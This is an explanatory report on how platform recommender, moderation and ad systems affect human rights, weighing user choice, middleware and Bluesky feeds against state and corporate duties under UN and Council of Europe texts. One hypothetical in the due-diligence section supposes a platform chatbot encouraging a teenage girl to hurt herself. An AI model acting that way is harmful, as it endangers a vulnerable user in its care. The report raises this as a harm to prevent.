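# Human rights protection against harm from platform algorithms, and the role of human oversight

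## Algorithmic systems on platforms and the rights they affect

Online platforms are services, such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), on which people publish, watch, shop and talk. Software now does most of the work that an editor or shopkeeper once did. It selects the posts each person sees, removes some of what people write, inserts advertisements and, increasingly, holds conversations. International human rights law protects several of the interests this software affects, including privacy, free expression and the freedom to form an opinion. But that law was developed with governments in mind, while most platforms belong to private companies, and users rarely see the software at work. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about who should protect those users.

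### How a feed orders posts

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a user sees in a feed, search results or a list of suggestions. Meta describes how Facebook's works in *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). The system gathers posts from the friends, pages and groups a user follows, except posts Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A small, fast model narrows these to about 500. Other models predict how the user would react to each remaining post, and the system combines the predictions into a single score for each post and ranks the posts by score. X's "For You" feed works in much the same way but draws heavily on accounts the user does not follow. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 and found that each feed starts from about 1,700 posts, drawn from both followed and unfollowed accounts.

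Recommendation algorithms predict how a user will react to a post mainly from past behaviour. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reduces the task to finding how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

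The score itself is usually a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's version as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k (a like, say, or a reply) and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and watching a video to the end 2, and has two posts to place:

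| Invented example | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Watch to end (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A: probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | |
| Post A: points | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| Post B: probability | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.35 | |
| Post B: points | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.70 | **1.54** |

Post B ranks above post A even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like A, because B is eight times as likely to draw a comment and a comment is worth ten likes. The score does not reflect why people comment, so a furious reply adds as many points as a grateful one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

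An algorithm forecasts how users will react to a post, but, as Li and Gao point out, the company judges how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of 5.0. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which rewarded lurid thumbnails. It then switched to expected watching time.

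### Moderation, advertising and chatbots

Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, restrict or label posts and to suspend accounts. To automate these decisions, engineers train a model on posts that do and do not break a rule. The model estimates the probability that each new post breaks the rule, and the company sets the thresholds at which software removes the post or passes it to a person.

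It is hard to say how much moderation is fully automated. The European Commission's public database of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU lists about 3.8 billion over a rolling 180-day period, 43% of them fully automated. That percentage doesn't describe social media, because Google Shopping alone supplies the large majority of entries, nearly all of them product listings, according to Kieran Maynard, who writes about the database on a personal blog. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but none in the database. Mistakes are not rare. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

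Demotion means lowering a post or account in the ranking so that fewer people see it, without removing it and often without telling its author. Meta predicts whether a post is "problematic" and combines that prediction with all its others to rank posts. In the invented example, a platform that suspected post B of breaking a rule might halve its score from 1.54 to 0.77. That is below A's 0.80, so A would rank first, though users could still find B if they looked for it. X's 2025 code also contains such multipliers for ordinary ranking. By default, it multiplies the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.5625, regardless of the reply's content.

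Small penalties on a post can greatly reduce its reach, because people who don't see it don't pass it on. In a simplified simulation from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cutting the chance that a user sees a post by 10% hardly changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

In ad targeting, an advertiser describes an audience and names a goal, such as clicks or sales. When a member of that audience opens the app, the platform auctions the empty ad slot. It typically combines each bid with the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. A bid of €1 per click can therefore beat a bid of €2 if the user is three times as likely to click on the lower bidder's ad. So the advertiser defines the audience, but the platform's model determines who within it sees the ad. A job ad open to everyone can be shown mostly to men without anyone having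 requested it.

Such predictions depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests, behaviour or traits. A company can act on a trait without asking about it. Some years ago Black users of Netflix complained that the service seemed to choose film images for them by race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask members their race. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that both can be true, because software can infer something close to race from viewing history. Bekavac and Mayer found a more direct treatment of politics in X's 2025 code, which can label each post as left, right or neutral and log how many of each kind a given viewer received. The logging is off by default, and a comment in the code states that the label does not affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts the comment, but the release does not show whether X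 has switched the logging on or where the logs would go.

Chatbots write new text, whereas the other systems select or suppress text that somebody else wrote. A chatbot runs on a language model, which engineers train on vast amounts of writing to predict what comes next and then adjust using ratings of its answers. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far and from standing instructions from the company, which the user normally does not see. Many products also store details from earlier conversations. Nobody else reads the exchange, so nobody else can notice if it goes wrong. A company's choices about what a chatbot may look up are just as hard to see. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Muse, Meta's AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" of web addresses includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

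These systems are becoming less separate. X has built its language model, Grok, into both ranking and moderation. In the 2025 code, Grok can attach 13 annotations to every post, and filters can then remove posts it has marked as spam, gore, adult or violent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta is merging language models with the systems that recommend posts and place advertisements.

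### Why users do not see it happen

Most people know that software arranges their feed. The software is "invisible" here only in the sense that users cannot see its individual decisions, such as which post displaced another or which inference led to an advertisement.

Each user sees one feed, without the hundreds of posts that scored lower or the order that other weights would have produced. Users do have some alternatives. Facebook offers a "Following" view with the newest posts first, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to offer an option without profiling. But switching views changes the whole feed at once, so users cannot tell from the comparison how the ranking affected any one post. They also cannot see a neighbour's feed. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, concludes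 that nearly everything about feeds except their final output is hidden from the public.

Even the author of a demoted post has little evidence of the demotion. Followers may still see the post, and a small audience isn't proof, because audience size varies enormously from one post to the next. The same variation leads some users to believe wrongly that a platform has suppressed them. When a platform restricts content for breaking the law or its own rules, including by demoting it, EU law requires an explanation. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the required contents, which include the facts relied on, the rule applied and whether the platform used automated means. A post that simply scores badly in the ranking has broken no rule, so its author gets no notice.

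X has recently disclosed more to users than the other platforms described here. In August 2026 it began a pilot of a page called Under the Hood, where users can check whether labels on their account or posts may be limiting their reach. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the pilot started with a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted ten times in the previous month. Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that by September the page also showed where local law had reduced a post's visibility. X still withholds the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking because, it says, publishing them would help spammers evade them. Meta gives a similar reason for disclosing less about the signals behind its demotions. The reason is fair, but withholding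 this information means users can learn that a label exists without being able to check whether it was deserved.

Other harms can be detected only by comparing many users' feeds. If a job advertisement goes mostly to men, a woman who never receives it sees another advertisement in its place and has no sign that anything is wrong. Li and Gao compared posts on X that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotations for posts linking to low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility ones. A ranking based on a weighted sum of engagement lets quick likes and reposts make up for the missing replies. When Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking with a rule that held posts back unless they were likely to draw enough replies and quotations, the low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by about 8%. This effect is modest and comes from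 a reconstruction of X's ranking, not the platform itself, but users could not detect an effect of this kind by scrolling, whatever its size.

### The rights at stake

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966. It binds the states that have joined it. Companies are not parties, but under the UN Guiding Principles, a 2011 standard, they should respect the same rights. Six of the Covenant's guarantees matter most for platforms. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not findings against any company.

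| Right | Article | How a platform's system might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | A platform infers a user's illness from the videos the user watches |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | 18 | A company tunes a chatbot to shift users' beliefs without telling them |
| Holding opinions without interference | 19(1) | A company secretly tilts a feed to move voters' views |
| Freedom of expression, including seeking and receiving information | 19(2) | Software removes a lawful post, or demotes it until hardly anyone finds it |
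| Equality and freedom from discrimination | 26 | A housing advertisement rarely reaches members of one ethnic group |
| Effective remedy | 2(3) | A suspended user cannot find out why, or where to complain |

These rights can conflict, and the same system can restrict both too much content and too little. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, guidance for businesses, notes that moderation algorithms suppress legitimate expression while also missing harmful content.

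People can get a remedy only if whoever made the decision gives reasons. In *Undermining Human Agency and Democratic Infrastructures?* (2018), Aust argued that people can dispute whether a government act respected their rights only if they know something about why it happened. Aust doubted that publishing code would be enough, because code explains very little. X's code releases partly support this doubt. The 2025 code shows a filter that acts on the label "spam" but doesn't show why a post receives that label.

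Human rights law separates absolute rights, which a state may never restrict, from rights that it may limit. The freedom to hold an opinion is absolute, as is the freedom to think and believe under Article 18. A state may restrict freedom of expression, but only if a law provides for the restriction, the restriction serves an aim listed in Article 19(3) (the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals), and it is necessary and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires. A clear law against inciting violence can meet these conditions. A law ordering platforms to delete whatever a filter rates as "offensive" would very probably fail because it is vague and too broad.

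The remaining rights fit the division less clearly. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so it allows interference that is lawful and proportionate. Article 26 allows different treatment on reasonable and objective grounds. The duty to provide a remedy applies when one of the other rights is breached.

When a state orders a platform to remove a post, both sides can accept that the order restricts expression and argue over whether the restriction is justified. But interference with opinion can never be justified, so the dispute is over whether interference occurred. Newspapers, advertisers and friends influence opinions every day without violating anyone's rights. Treating all influence as interference would make every ranked feed unlawful, while a company could lawfully manipulate people in secret if only coercion counted. The Covenant's text does not define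 which kinds of influence between these extremes count as interference.

There are four main views on who should protect users. Some people would leave protection mainly to users, provided that platforms inform them and give them workable settings. Others would rely on human rights duties, with states making and enforcing law and companies answering for their effects on people. A third group wants a person to review the system's decisions. A fourth would place responsibility on the organisation that designs and runs the system, under outside checks. They disagree about whether these systems influence people without their noticing, whether users can protect themselves with warnings and settings, whether human reviewers catch the errors, whether legal duties change what platforms do, and whether liability for design threatens free expression.

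## The case for leaving protection mainly to informed users

The case for leaving protection mainly to users starts from the fact that people can want opposite things from the same app. A nurse coming off a night shift may want jokes and no politics, while a campaign organiser wants every local argument, especially the angry ones. Users know what they came for, what an hour of scrolling does to their mood, and when their interests have changed. A regulator can at best know what suits people on average, and the company knows mostly what users have clicked on.

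A regulator cannot fall back on a neutral feed either. Sorting posts by time is also an algorithm, if a very simple one, as Graber (2023) points out in *Algorithmic choice*. (Jay Graber then ran Bluesky, a social network that resembles X.) *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) argues that no algorithm is free of values and that sorting by time favours whoever posts most often. So anyone who prescribes a healthy feed has to decide how much anger, gossip or politics is good for other adults. That decision may be partisan, and in a divided country the losing side will call it so.

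The regulator may also be mistaken. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a classic text for liberal critics of paternalism (restricting people for their own good), argues that whoever silences an opinion assumes infallibility. Mill adds that people admit they are fallible but give this little weight when judging a particular case. This argument works well against a rule on which political posts a feed may show, but less well against a rule on autoplay, which doesn't require the regulator to judge what is true.

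Francis Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, distrusts companies and governments equally in this role. Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, welcomed Twitter and Facebook's removal of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but was troubled that they had the power to do so. Fukuyama wrote, a year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, that anyone content to let platforms protect democracy should imagine Twitter in the hands of a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch.

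Fukuyama is no more hopeful about regulators in the United States. The country's former Fairness Doctrine required balance from broadcasters, and he asks whether a modern version would force media to give balanced coverage to the false claim that the 2020 election was stolen, which perhaps a third of voters believed. He accepts that Germany or Denmark can regulate the internet, because people there agree more and have more trust in their governments. This part of his argument is therefore about American politics and does not necessarily apply to Europe.

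### The tools

Users can protect themselves only if they have tools such as disclosure, consent and settings. Disclosure lets them know that a system is ranking, labelling or targeting, and roughly on what basis. X's Under the Hood page is a recent example. Consent lets them refuse a use of their data, such as profiling for advertisements. Settings let them change how the system behaves, such as by muting a word or turning off autoplay. In March 2021 Facebook let users override its ranking with a newest-first feed and control who could comment on their public posts, as City AM reported in *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*.

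The argument that people know their own interests best applies to adults, so parental controls give such decisions to a parent. A parent might cap the hours a child spends in an app or limit who can send the child messages. Companies do not always offer these tools voluntarily. According to DiResta and Kramer, Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced nearly all the US states' attorneys general.

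Media literacy means teaching people to judge sources and to recognise how a feed influences them. Software can help them judge sources. NewsGuard, a browser add-on, scored the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021).

Most of these tools adjust a system that the platform built and still runs. A more ambitious proposal would let users replace the ranking algorithm.

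### Middleware

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by Fukuyama proposed "middleware", third-party software that ranks, filters or labels what users see on a platform. The platform would still host the accounts and posts, but each user would choose an outside provider, which would apply its own rules to those posts. Users who disliked the results could switch providers without leaving the platform or losing contact with friends there.

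Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, imagine feeds from the *New York Times*, Fox News, *Sports Illustrated* or a local church. Users would choose a name they trusted, much as people choose a newspaper, without needing to understand how it ranked posts. This partly answers the complaint that ordinary users cannot evaluate an algorithm, but it helps only those who have a provider they trust.

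Fukuyama considered four alternatives to middleware in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021) and found each inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data elsewhere, and privacy law. Fukuyama gave some of the reasons in a reply to critics a few months later. Antitrust cases take years, and a break-up might achieve little because people join the platforms that others already use. Limits on collecting data might even protect Facebook and Google, which already hold so much of it.

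By then Fukuyama had also scaled the idea down. Middleware could in principle take over a platform's whole interface, but only a lighter version seemed politically feasible, one that adds labels or credibility ratings to what the platform serves. Platforms would still do the costly work of filtering out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement. Middleware would handle political content, although Fukuyama admitted that the line between political and nonpolitical content is hard to draw.

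Critics replied that some middleware providers would spread falsehoods on purpose, which Fukuyama does not deny. According to Stanford HAI, the aim is to reduce the platforms' power over debate without creating another power to clean it up. Hogg and colleagues favour middleware but worry that people will choose feeds that confirm what they believe, such as a possible "QAnon feed" for followers of that conspiracy theory.

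### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Middleware for ranking remained mostly a proposal until Bluesky launched custom feeds in May 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, call them its first large-scale use. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets outside services read public posts and work with the app. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds* documents what happens when a user opens one:

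1. The app asks Bluesky's server for the feed.
2. The server looks up the feed's public record, which gives the address of the outside service that runs it, called a feed generator.
3. The server sends that service a request with a signed token identifying the user.
4. The feed generator chooses posts by whatever method it likes and returns an ordered list of their identifiers, without the posts themselves.
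5. Bluesky's server fills in the text, author details and counts of likes, and sends the finished feed to the app.

The user only has to tap a feed to see posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, notes that the list can include any post on the network, even from authors the user doesn't follow. The outside operator therefore chooses which posts appear and in what order. The token also identifies the user to the operator, so a user who leaves one company's ranking may give some data to an operator they don't know.

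A feed generator can be very simple. Most of the feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed match keywords or hashtags, using free tools that other people built. One news feed accepts posts only from a vetted list of news organisations. For moderation, Bluesky users can similarly subscribe to outside "labelers", who tag posts as, say, gore or hate speech. Each user then decides whether to hide the tagged posts, see a warning or ignore the label.

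In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 creators. The network does not record who reads a feed, so they counted likes as subscriptions. About 39,000 feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total on a network with 31.8 million active accounts, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked one. People can read a feed without liking it, but the figures suggest that a large supply of feeds has not made choosing one common.

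By September 2026 the most-liked custom feed was For You, which gives each user personalised recommendations based on what people with similar likes have liked. Around 72,000 people used it in April, when Willison (2026), in *Serving the For You feed*, described how its creator runs it from a gaming PC in a living room. Zhou and colleagues see its success as a sign that an open system can reproduce the centralised, personalised feeds it was meant to replace. A defender of user choice could fairly answer that people had tens of thousands of alternatives and preferred this one. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) blames central control, opacity and the pursuit of engagement above all else, so on this reading the older view was never opposed to personalisation itself.

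However, outside feeds do not compete with Bluesky's own on equal terms. Bluesky gives new users its default feeds, and feed creators complain that it does little to show users the alternatives. Its own Discover feed has drawn on data about clicks and views that outsiders could not see, although one creator told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky had recently begun sharing such data. The developer of a free tool that hosts thousands of feeds also said that donations from about 150 sponsors no longer covered the server bills. Fukuyama's group expected such funding problems and wanted regulation to make platforms share advertising revenue with middleware providers.

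### How much responsibility falls on users

In the strong form of this view, users alone are responsible for the consequences of their choices once the company has informed them. The moderate form relies first on user choice and uses law to address the harms that user choice does not prevent.

The strong form of this case is hard to find in print. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, came fairly close in *You and the Algorithm* (2021), a reply to films and books that depict users as controlled by the platforms. City AM quotes his warning against the "false comfort" of believing that machines have simply manipulated us. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objected that Clegg treats everyone as a rational decision-maker and overlooks a ranking system built for profit. But Clegg also called for elected institutions to set new internet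 rules and said that companies must design their products responsibly. His position is moderate, though it was also convenient for Facebook, whose own design was under attack.

Fukuyama is further from the strong form of this case, since he has called for a specialised US agency for digital regulation. Bluesky doesn't leave everything to users either. Hogg and colleagues note that it sets moderation standards for spam and other serious problems across its main service.

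The strong form has two weaknesses that informing users better would not fix. One is that it doesn't address harm to other people. If someone posts a woman's home address and urges others to harass her, a filter can hide the post from her, but everyone else can still read it and act on it. The argument from autonomy is strongest where a choice affects only the person making it, and much of what platforms carry affects other people too.

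The other weakness is that platforms decide which tools may exist. Block Together let Twitter users share lists of blocked accounts until Twitter stopped list exports. Block Party, which helped people block and mute in bulk, turned to a different product after Twitter began charging for access to its data. ProMarket reports Madhavi Singh's argument that a few companies could come to control middleware too, unless the law requires platforms to give outsiders access and keeps the businesses structurally separate. So on a closed platform, users probably can't choose freely among feeds unless a law requires the platform to let them. That supports the moderate version of the view on its own terms. Rules against dark patterns also fit, since someone tricked by an interface has not really chosen.

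### Choosing what one cannot see

The main objection in principle is that choice means little when people cannot see what a system has already chosen for them. Someone who picks "For You" over "Following", for example, is choosing by the feeds' names, without seeing how the system decides what to show.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related point about careers and other large life decisions. People can appear to choose freely, and feel no pressure, after an opaque system has determined which options look realistic or desirable. Ji stresses that this can happen even when people have many options. A feed matters much less than a career, but if the point applies to feeds, adding more of them will not help when all of them are opaque. The point also threatens the view's first premise, because if a feed has helped to form someone's interests,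 that person's knowledge of those interests is weaker evidence that the feed serves that person well.

Defenders reply that better tools can make the choices visible. MySky, a Bluesky feed with over 60,000 daily users in September 2026, is the most developed attempt so far. AT Protocol's *MySky*, by its co-creator Jonathan Stray, describes a panel that shows every stage of the ranking. Users set how much the feed draws on accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, familiar subjects and generally popular posts. They also weight two scores, one for how likely they are to react to a post and one for how "constructive" it is, meaning whether it shows qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect.

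The weights work like those in the earlier invented example. Suppose a furious post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.7. With MySky's default of equal weights, the thoughtful post ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the user turns constructiveness down to zero, the furious one ranks well above it. Another panel, "Why Am I Seeing This?", shows where each post came from and how the scores affected its position. In March 2026, the Bluesky team began testing Attie, an app for people who would rather not move sliders. It builds a feed from a request in ordinary language, as The Indian Express reported in *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026).

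This is a good reply for feeds, because it shows that opacity is largely the company's choice, not a technical necessity. It does not show whether many people will use such controls. Some opacity also remains, since a user can see that constructiveness counts for half the score without knowing why the model rates one post as more constructive than another. MySky's code is open, but most users will have to trust someone else to read it.

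The reply also applies more easily to Bluesky, where posts are public, than to Facebook, where people share mostly with friends. Fukuyama conceded that an outside provider might need permission from everyone in a circle of friends before it could rank their posts.

Removals are harder still to address, because a feed can rank only the posts that remain. Fukuyama acknowledged that users notice takedowns less than promotion because takedowns are invisible, and cited reports of platforms suppressing pro-Palestinian posts and critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The working group had not decided whether middleware should be able to block posts itself, or whether platforms should leave more posts up and let middleware label them.

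## The case for human rights duties on states and companies

User choice protects only people who notice that something is wrong. A 15-year-old girl in distress may not notice that her feed has filled with videos about self-harm, or know how to change it. Supporters of human rights duties want to hold responsible whoever can prevent such harm, whether or not the user complains or finds the right setting. Companies can prevent it because they run the systems, and states can because they make the laws companies must follow.

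### How human rights law reaches companies

Human rights treaties bind states, so anyone who wants to rely on them against a company needs a way to connect the company to the treaty. Lawyers point to the state's duty to protect people from others, the company's own responsibility to respect rights, and statutes that make parts of both binding.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) restate that states must protect people from abuse by third parties, including businesses, as well as avoid violating rights themselves. This duty is a standard of conduct, so a state is not responsible for every harm a company does, but it is responsible for failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such harm. A government would not breach the duty because one child saw one harmful video, but it might well do so if it knew that feeds regularly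 showed children such videos and it left them with no law, regulator or court to turn to.

Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whatever the state does, and it goes beyond obeying national law. It covers all internationally recognised rights and applies to businesses of every size. However, the UN Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, and they leave legal liability mostly to national law. A company that ignores them does not break a treaty, though it may lose its reputation or some investors.

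A parliament can close that gap by passing a statute. In the EU, for instance, the Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The DSA turns rights from the Charter into duties for private platforms.

### Due diligence, step by step

Most large companies already manage risk, but mainly risk to themselves, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent, track and report its harmful effects on people's rights. The UN Guiding Principles set out these four steps and also call for remedy when harm has already happened.

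Suppose the 15-year-old lingers on a video about self-harm after a bad day at school. The recommender system treats the long view as interest and finds her another, and within a few weeks such videos make up a third of her feed. (The case is invented, and so are the measures below. The UN text sets out the steps for businesses in general and does not mention feeds.)

1. **Assess.** The company looks for people its system may hurt, before it launches or changes a product and regularly afterwards. It draws on experts and consults those affected, here teenagers, parents and clinicians. It could also run test accounts that linger on sad videos and measure how fast the feed changes. An average over all users would miss this girl, because most people's feeds contain hardly any self-harm videos.
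2. **Act.** The company gives the problem to someone with the authority and budget to fix it. That person might keep such videos out of minors' recommendations, or stop the system from counting a long view of one as interest.
3. **Track.** The company checks whether the fix worked, using numbers and feedback from the people affected. The number of videos removed would be a poor measure, since it could rise while the girl's feed stayed the same. The share of minors' viewing that such videos make up would be better.
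4. **Communicate.** A company whose work carries severe risks should report on them formally, with enough detail for outsiders to judge its response.
5. **Remedy.** If the company caused the harm or contributed to it, it should provide a remedy or help to provide one. For this girl that might mean a reset feed, an apology, money towards treatment, and a change to the ranking so that the same thing does not happen to others.

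A company that can't do everything at once should start with the harms that are most severe or that would become irreparable if it waited. Self-harm ranks near the top on both counts. But a filter that hid every mention of self-harm would also hide helplines and accounts of recovery, which the girl has a right to look for and may badly need.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

A company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in a harm. The UN Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. The examples in this table are an interpretation.

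| Involvement | In the self-harm example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | The videos are merely sad, but the ranking shows her hundreds of them, and the repetition does the damage | Stop it and provide a remedy |
| Contributes | Another user posts a video encouraging self-harm, and the ranking picks it out for her | End its own part, use its influence to reduce the rest, and help with a remedy |
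| Directly linked | A friend sends her the video, which the platform only hosts | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, with no responsibility to provide a remedy itself |

Companies have an obvious interest in the bottom row. A platform might argue that users made the videos and it merely carried them. That argument works for a video the girl opens from a friend's message, but it is hard to accept for a feed, where the company's own system selected the video for her out of hundreds of candidates. Under the UN text, a company's activities also include omissions, so a platform that discovered the pattern while assessing its risks and did not change the ranking would have an even weaker case.

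The hard part of due diligence is often having enough influence over others, which the UN text calls leverage. A clothing brand may have little leverage over a distant factory, but a platform doesn't have this excuse with its own feed, because it can change the ranking whenever it likes.

The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) applies the same principles to suppliers, developers and operators of AI systems. If a platform builds its chatbot on another firm's model and the chatbot encourages the girl to hurt herself, both firms have to examine how they were involved.

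### Freedom of thought and opinion

The girl's rights to health and to protection as a child already support everything above. Some human rights lawyers go further and argue that platforms can interfere with the mind itself. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly, makes this argument most fully. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports on how states treat that right.

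The argument is strong because the right to freedom of thought is absolute, even in a public emergency. Shaheed proposes that the right has four parts: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and states should foster conditions in which people can think freely. Profiling is relevant to the first two parts because software may infer someone's politics or sexuality, and somebody else may then act on the inference. Shaheed considers that punishing people for inferred thoughts may violate the right even if the inference is wrong. Feeds and targeted advertising are relevant mainly to the third part, because they may alter what people think.

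Little case law supports this, as Shaheed admits. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has decided almost no cases on freedom of thought, and the European Court of Human Rights tends to decide such cases on other grounds. One scholar told Shaheed that freedom of thought is the only human right without any real application. Of the rulings Shaheed cites, the most relevant to platforms is from Spain's Constitutional Court, which found that political microtargeting (using personal data to tailor messages to small groups of voters) threatened the constitutional principle of ideological freedom.

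European governments had voiced the same worry two years earlier. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and its Committee of Ministers represents their governments. In its 2019 declaration on *the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*, the Committee warned that finely targeted persuasion below the level of awareness may affect people's "cognitive autonomy", meaning their ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. The Committee also called these effects underexplored, so the declaration is stronger evidence that governments were concerned than that people were being harmed.

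After the declaration, the ministers advised governments through the Council of Europe's recommendation on *the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020), which is also non-binding but far more specific. Under it, states should make human rights impact assessments compulsory for every high-risk algorithmic system and require the refusal of systems too opaque for practical human oversight. Companies should submit high-risk systems to regular independent review, publish figures on complaints and their outcomes, and ensure that people who want to contest a decision can reach a human reviewer.

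Most platforms routinely test new rankings on some of their users, and one rule in the Council of Europe recommendation would change this daily practice. An experiment likely to affect human rights significantly would need an impact assessment beforehand and the informed consent of the people in it. The recommendation also calls on states to ban experiments designed to deceive or exploit. These rules would cover a test of how much distressing material keeps teenagers watching, but not a test of button colours.

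### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The Covenant's drafters agreed that its ban on coercion did not cover moral or intellectual persuasion. Shaheed reports that scholars divide impermissible influence into three categories: coercion, such as threats; modification, which acts directly on the brain; and manipulation, which works through a person's psychology and controls it. The argument against feeds has to be about manipulation, because feeds don't threaten anyone or alter brain chemistry by stimulation or drugs.

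For that Shaheed offers four factors, which a court or regulator would weigh case by case:

- **Consent:** whether the person agreed to the practice, freely and knowing what it involved.
- **Concealment:** whether a reasonable person would realise that someone was trying to influence them.
- **Power:** whether the influencer has much more power than the person, and uses it to push one narrative and exclude others.
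- **Harm:** whether the influence aims at harm or leads to it. Some commentators treat this as essential, while others think it only makes a violation worse.

If a platform's owner secretly raises every post that favours one candidate, that is a strong case of manipulation, even if the candidate would govern well. Users did not agree to this and cannot see it, and the owner has far more power over the debate than any single voter. Concealment seems to be the main reason this is manipulative, because if the owner had announced the policy at the top of every feed, the platform would look much more like a partisan newspaper.

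The Council of Europe declaration calls on states to hold public debates about where influence becomes manipulation. It suggests that influence may be manipulative if it is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the independence of someone's decisions. Taken alone, the cognitive bias criterion is too broad. A shop that charges €9.99 instead of €10 exploits a cognitive bias, but it would be absurd to find that the shop had breached an absolute right. Campaigners find the right so attractive because it is absolute, but courts will probably define interference narrowly for the same reason.

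The self-harm feed is a harder case than the tilted feed. The girl did not knowingly agree to it, and the company has far more power than she has. But nobody at the company wants to change what she thinks about self-harm, and the system is designed only to increase her viewing time. If a harmful effect on someone's thoughts were enough to violate freedom of thought, a bleak novel could violate it too. Shaheed allows for extra protection for children and notes that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged states to ban digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought. A lawyer acting for the girl would still do better to rely on her rights to health and to protection as a child, because neither requires proof of manipulation.

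### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Unlike declarations and recommendations, the treaty would legally bind the states that join it. Its definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations, so the definition covers algorithmic feeds.

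Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights. They must also protect democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely, which puts part of the freedom-of-thought argument into a binding text. Other articles require transparency, accountability, equal treatment, privacy, remedies for violations, and continuing risk assessment. Most of these are general principles that each state must turn into its own law. The convention has no court of its own, and states report to a conference of the parties.

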